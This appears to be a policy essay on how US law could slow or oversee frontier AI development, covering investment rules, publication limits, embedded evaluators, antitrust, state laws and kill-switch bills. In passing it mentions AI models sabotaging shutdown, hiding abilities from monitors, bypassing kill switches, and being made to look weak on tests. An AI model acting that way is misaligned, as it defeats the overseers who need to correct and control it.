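A government has far more power over its own companies than over a foreign rival. It can demand their records, send in inspectors and prosecute people who lie to the inspectors. But some limits are much easier to enforce than others. In the United States, Congress could restrict investment fairly easily, officials can almost never stop somebody from publishing, and nobody has yet tried to regulate the speed of research by law.

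### Restricting investment

The United States already bans some investment in AI, though only in China. Under a Treasury Department rule in force since 2 January 2025, Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. The ban also covers systems of any size intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Americans may invest in companies developing other systems trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

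If an investor breaks the rule, the Treasury can impose a fine of about $378,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is larger, and can force the investor to sell the stake. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison. In December 2025, Congress passed a law that extends the programme to more countries and technologies and gives the Treasury until March 2027 to write new rules.

The US Treasury mostly learns about deals from the investors. They have to find out how much compute the Chinese company used, and they may have no good way to check the answer. It can also be unclear whether a company is developing an AI system at all. Semafor reported in 2025 that the Treasury had questioned the American venture firm Benchmark about its investment in Manus, which built its AI agent on other companies' models.

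The rule also exempts purchases of publicly traded shares and most ordinary loans. Those exemptions make sense for a rule aimed at China, which has plenty of its own money, because American officials worried more about the management help, contacts and prestige that American investors bring. But a policy to slow AI at home would aim to limit the money itself. A domestic copy of the rule would miss nearly all of the biggest American developers' funding, most of which comes from customers, bonds and listed shares.

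The thresholds would also be far too low. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, and 10^23 would cost about $140,000. The ban would apply to many domestic companies that are far from the frontier, and university groups would have to report their funding.

A better domestic rule would put the duty on the company that receives the money. There are only a few frontier developers, and they already disclose a good deal. A private company that sells securities usually has to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days, and a listed company publishes its accounts. Congress could bar companies above some high threshold from raising new capital unless auditors confirmed that they were complying with a limit on capability research. The president probably couldn't do this alone,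 because the emergency powers behind the China rule apply to threats largely from abroad.

Companies would look for ways around a funding rule. A customer could pay years in advance, a chip maker could supply hardware on credit, or a parent company could move money to its AI division. The rule would also hurt developers that depend on investors much more than Google, which can pay for research out of advertising profits. So a funding rule is probably more useful as a punishment for breaking some other limit than as the limit itself.

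### Why the government can rarely stop publication

A prior restraint is an order that forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

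In March 1979, the US government persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to order *The Progressive*, a magazine, not to print an article about the hydrogen bomb. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever works it out. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. That September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The order lasted about six months, and no higher court decided whether it was lawful.

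No law treats AI research this way, as secret from the moment it is created. Congress could pass one for something narrow, such as instructions for making a pathogen, and courts might well uphold it. A law covering every method that makes models more capable would be much harder to defend, because the harm is less direct and the same methods have many innocent uses.

Daniel Bernstein's case is closer to AI. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it, but the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. They found that officials had too much discretion and no firm deadline, and that an applicant who lost could not get a prompt hearing in court. The appeals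 court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final ruling.

A licensing system for AI papers would at least have to avoid those faults, so it would need clear standards, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a judge. Model weights may be easier to restrict than papers. The judges who sided with Bernstein stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a model's billions of trained numbers that way. Courts have not yet settled the question.

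The government's own policy also favours openness. A directive that President Reagan signed in 1985 leaves the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires secrecy, officials are supposed to classify the work. Fundamental research means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, so the directive protects university research but not a company's trade secrets. But officials can't do much to restrict companies through classification, since they can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

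Export controls look more promising because they cover information as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export. However, the rules generally exempt published information and the results of fundamental research. This creates an odd incentive, because a company might escape the controls on a powerful private model by putting its weights online for everyone.

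In 2026, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's most capable models, and the company withdrew them worldwide. Rep. Ted Lieu's office objects in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut the systems down. The order worked on a product that one company controlled, but it could not have recalled a paper or a set of weights that thousands of people had already copied.

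Attaching conditions to money is much easier. A scientist who accepts a grant can agree to show risky results to a reviewer before publishing them, and the funder can stop paying if the scientist breaks the agreement. Courts generally accept such conditions as long as the funder doesn't try to control what people say outside the funded project. Contracts can be stricter still. In 1980, the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's profits from a book because he had broken his promise to submit it for review before publication.

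Frontier AI companies take few research grants, but they want other things from the government, including classified contracts and electricity connections. Officials could ask for pre-publication review in return. This arrangement would bind only the companies that agreed to it, and it would not stop an employee from leaking a method or a foreign laboratory from finding it independently.

### Watching research from the inside

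A company can speed up its research without raising money or publishing anything, so outsiders may see no sign of it for months. This is the main argument for embedded evaluators, people from outside the company who work there and can see what its staff see.

They are one of five principles that Dario Amodei proposed for a federal law on 30 November 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

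1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. They would also disclose serious incidents, sharing the sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test every frontier model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block the model's release and also its training or internal use.
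3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build later ones, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training and internal use is the most important on the list, because a regulator that can only stop releases cannot control the unreleased models that worry people most, including those behind the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

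Other dangerous industries already have resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant and normally moves them after seven years to keep them from growing too friendly with the people they inspect. An AI evaluator with similar access could read code, track how teams use their chips and talk to engineers. But an evaluator who finds a violation can't do anything about it unless there is an agency that must listen and has the power to act. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but the company does so voluntarily.

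### What would a speed limit have to measure?

A waiting period sounds simple, but an inspector would have to settle several awkward questions before enforcing one.

The law would first have to define "significantly greater capabilities", Amodei's phrase. Suppose it meant a gain of five points on some index of capability. A company could then finish a new model every month, each four points better than the last, and gain 20 points in five months without ever having to wait. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that had already completed its wait. The second model would then be eight points ahead and would have to wait. The regulator would also need to run the tests itself, since a company would have a reason to make its model look weak.

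The second difficulty is deciding when the waiting period starts. Developers train a model in several stages and can use unfinished versions in the meantime. If the wait began only when the company declared the model complete, researchers could already have been using it for weeks. The law would have to cover unfinished versions and restart the waiting period after any large update.

Then somebody has to decide which uses to forbid. Anthropic's voluntary rule covers research aimed at improving future models, but the same AI might write code for both a customer product and a training experiment. Inspectors could require the company to record every internal request, along with the model version and project, and then check a random sample. They would also have to stop researchers from distilling the new model into an older one. Forbidding all internal use except safety testing during the wait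 would be simpler. This would cost companies more, but evaluators could enforce it by checking who had access.

A limit on the pace of the whole industry would be even harder to enforce. Even with weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could say only that the company's models were improving between 1.5 and 2.8 times as fast as before. If the legal maximum had been twice the earlier pace, a court could not have told whether Anthropic had broken the law. Chips are much easier to count than capabilities are to measure. This is a strong practical reason to prefer a cap on research compute, even though it limits progress only indirectly.

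Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote in October that some of the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still deciding "if or how they can be converted into policy language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better systems for detecting misuse. It has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following, including some of its most senior capability researchers. These steps are a sacrifice for a company in a race. But the day before Amodei announced the latest of them, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the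 leap in its newest Gemini model. Amodei thinks one company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk.

### Why can't the companies just agree?

Competition law is an obstacle to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to produce less, or to hold back a better product, is close to the standard example of what it forbids. A company can be fined up to $100 million, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years. Anybody who lost money because of the agreement can sue for three times the loss.

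An agreement among companies to delay better AI models would look rather like one the US Justice Department challenged in 1969, though its purpose would be much nobler. The department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing equipment that reduced pollution from cars. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to make such agreements in future.

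Antitrust law might prohibit AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if their purpose is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry couldn't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed on a slower pace would be making almost the same argument.

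Antitrust law allows rivals to lobby together for a law, and they can usually develop safety standards or share information about attacks. They run into legal trouble when they agree on how much to build or when to release it. An AI company's lawyers would probably advise against even a cautious agreement of that kind, since the company could spend years defending it in court.

Government approval can reduce the danger, but it depends on what sort of approval it is:

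- The Justice Department can state in a letter that it doesn't intend to sue. Customers and state governments could still do so.
- Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement that serves national defence. Companies that follow it have a defence in court. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would do. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.
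- Congress can pass an exemption written for AI. It could cover limits on capability research but not prices or wages, and require officials to attend the meetings and keep records.
- Congress can impose the limit itself. Companies that obey a law don't need to agree on anything.

The last option is the most straightforward, and it would also bind companies that would have refused to sign an agreement. Section 708 could be used sooner because it is already law, though somebody would probably challenge the idea that slowing American AI serves national defence. A president's informal approval is not an option because it doesn't change the law.

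### The White House Accord

In September the companies got something close to the president's blessing. On the 29th, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI in general) with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

Mascellino describes four layers in the accord. Companies should monitor what their frontier models can do and whether the models behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

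A company that broke the accord would have little to fear, because it contains no penalties and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't limit speed, so a company could pass all four layers while automating its research as fast as its chips allowed. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Basu, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The outside audits could still be useful if the auditors see enough, since a later law would need people who know how to do them.

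### What the states require

Three states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November that New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to report incidents within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as the first to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

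These laws make it easier to see what companies are doing, which would be necessary to enforce any later limit, but none of them limits how fast a company may improve its models. The protection for whistleblowers could matter more than it seems to, because an employee who knows about an undisclosed training run may be a better source than any audit.

The fines are tiny for large AI companies. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone is unlikely to change a decision worth billions of dollars, though companies may obey anyway to protect their reputations.

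### Bills to shut down or ban AI systems

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. The table compares three bills.

| Bill | What it covers | What the government could do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that took over $100 million of compute to train | Order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order |
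| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Require developers to take part in federal testing | At least $1 million a day |
| Sanders–Casar bill (September 2026) | Superintelligence and the most advanced AI | Ban the first, and pause the second until safety rules exist | Up to 20 years in prison for some violations |

The two numerical thresholds are closer than they look. With a chip that rents for $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. The thresholds will diverge as chips get cheaper, because a fixed sum will buy more operations. A limit in operations would then cover models that cost less to train, while a limit in dollars would allow more powerful ones. Neither accounts for improvements from better algorithms, so either would need regular updates. The Department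 of Homeland Security would update the kill-switch definitions annually under the bill described in Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) days after OpenAI disclosed the July incident. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. They would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days, including unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and cases where a model sabotages a shutdown or hides an ability from its monitors. The bill calls for measures "calibrated to the severity and immediacy" of the risk, beginning with throttling, or slowing the system down.

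The kill switch bill is meant for emergencies, so it would hardly affect the pace of research in normal times. It might also fail in an emergency. DW, the German broadcaster, reports concerns that models may become sophisticated enough to bypass a kill switch, and notes that the government would still depend on the companies to cooperate. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, puts the fine for refusing to comply at up to $20 million a day, which is about 11% of what Anthropic earned each day in the third quarter. If shutting down its main model cost a company most of its revenue, paying the fine would be cheaper. Officials would need a stronger threat, such as prosecuting executives or cutting the power to a data centre.

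The Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Act's list of incidents is very broad, and includes loss of control, deception by AI systems, and major harm to economic competition and labour markets. Testers who have to consider all of these might well pay less attention to the catastrophic ones.

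The Sanders–Casar bill has the hardest definition to apply. According to Cappelletti, it defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Existing models already exceed people at many mental tasks, so a court would have to decide how many are enough. An inspector could test for the destructive abilities only after somebody had built the system, which the bill is supposed to prevent. The temporary pause is easier to enforce, since it could start by covering every training run above a certain size. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

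Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would establish federal oversight of both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. This kind of bill is relevant to the pace of AI progress because it covers development.

These bills will have better prospects after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has called AI a top priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate after an election in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI.

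### Would the companies write their own rules?

A company can capture regulation by asking for rules so expensive that only large firms can follow them, or by helping to write rules so weak that it hardly has to change. Critics of pacing usually complain about the first. But most of the laws and bills above exempt small developers, so a start-up would not have to pay for audits until it outgrew the exemption.

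The second kind seems the more serious danger, and Anthropic provided an example. In October, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would have to report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but the companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

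"Imminent" risk is a very demanding standard for a technology whose worst dangers may appear without warning. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He attributes the draft's weakness to Anthropic's business interests. Cimino replied that the draft didn't include everything the company ultimately wants in law. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

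Six weeks later, Amodei asked for more than the draft had contained. He wanted the government to be able to block models that pose an "unacceptable risk", and wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Companies that complied would still have to pay for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the draft, strongly agreed about state laws and liability. So public criticism changed what the company says it wants, though it may accept something different when Congress negotiates the wording.

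Paid evaluators are a weak point in any of these schemes. An evaluation firm that relies on a few rich clients has a reason to please them, even if no single payment depends on a result. The government could collect a fee from each company, choose the evaluators itself, and rotate them as it does nuclear inspectors. It would still have trouble finding people who understand frontier models but have not worked for the companies and do not hope to.

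### Would the government abuse the power?

A president who could block any frontier model could use that power to punish a company that criticised him, or to demand that its models describe him more favourably. Officials could also keep a model from the public while intelligence agencies went on using it. This worry is particularly reasonable in 2026, when Basu calls the head of the company that argues most loudly for regulation a "MAGA bogeyman".

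Vague definitions make enforcement powers easier to abuse. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the Kill Switch Act defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer didn't intend. Most large models probably do something like this every day, so an official who wanted an excuse to act against one company could easily find one.

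Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process could include published criteria, written reasons, and a right to challenge an order in court within days. An emergency order could take effect at once but lapse after a short time unless a judge confirmed it. Rules that apply equally to all companies, such as a cap on research compute, leave officials less room for favouritism than a separate judgement about each model.

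The government already has considerable power over AI companies, as it showed when it applied export law to Anthropic's models, and it could misuse that power even if no new law is passed. A statute with clear limits could protect companies better than the present arrangement, in which officials use whichever existing law seems to fit. But a statute would also make interference routine, and a future government might remove its safeguards while keeping the powers it grants.
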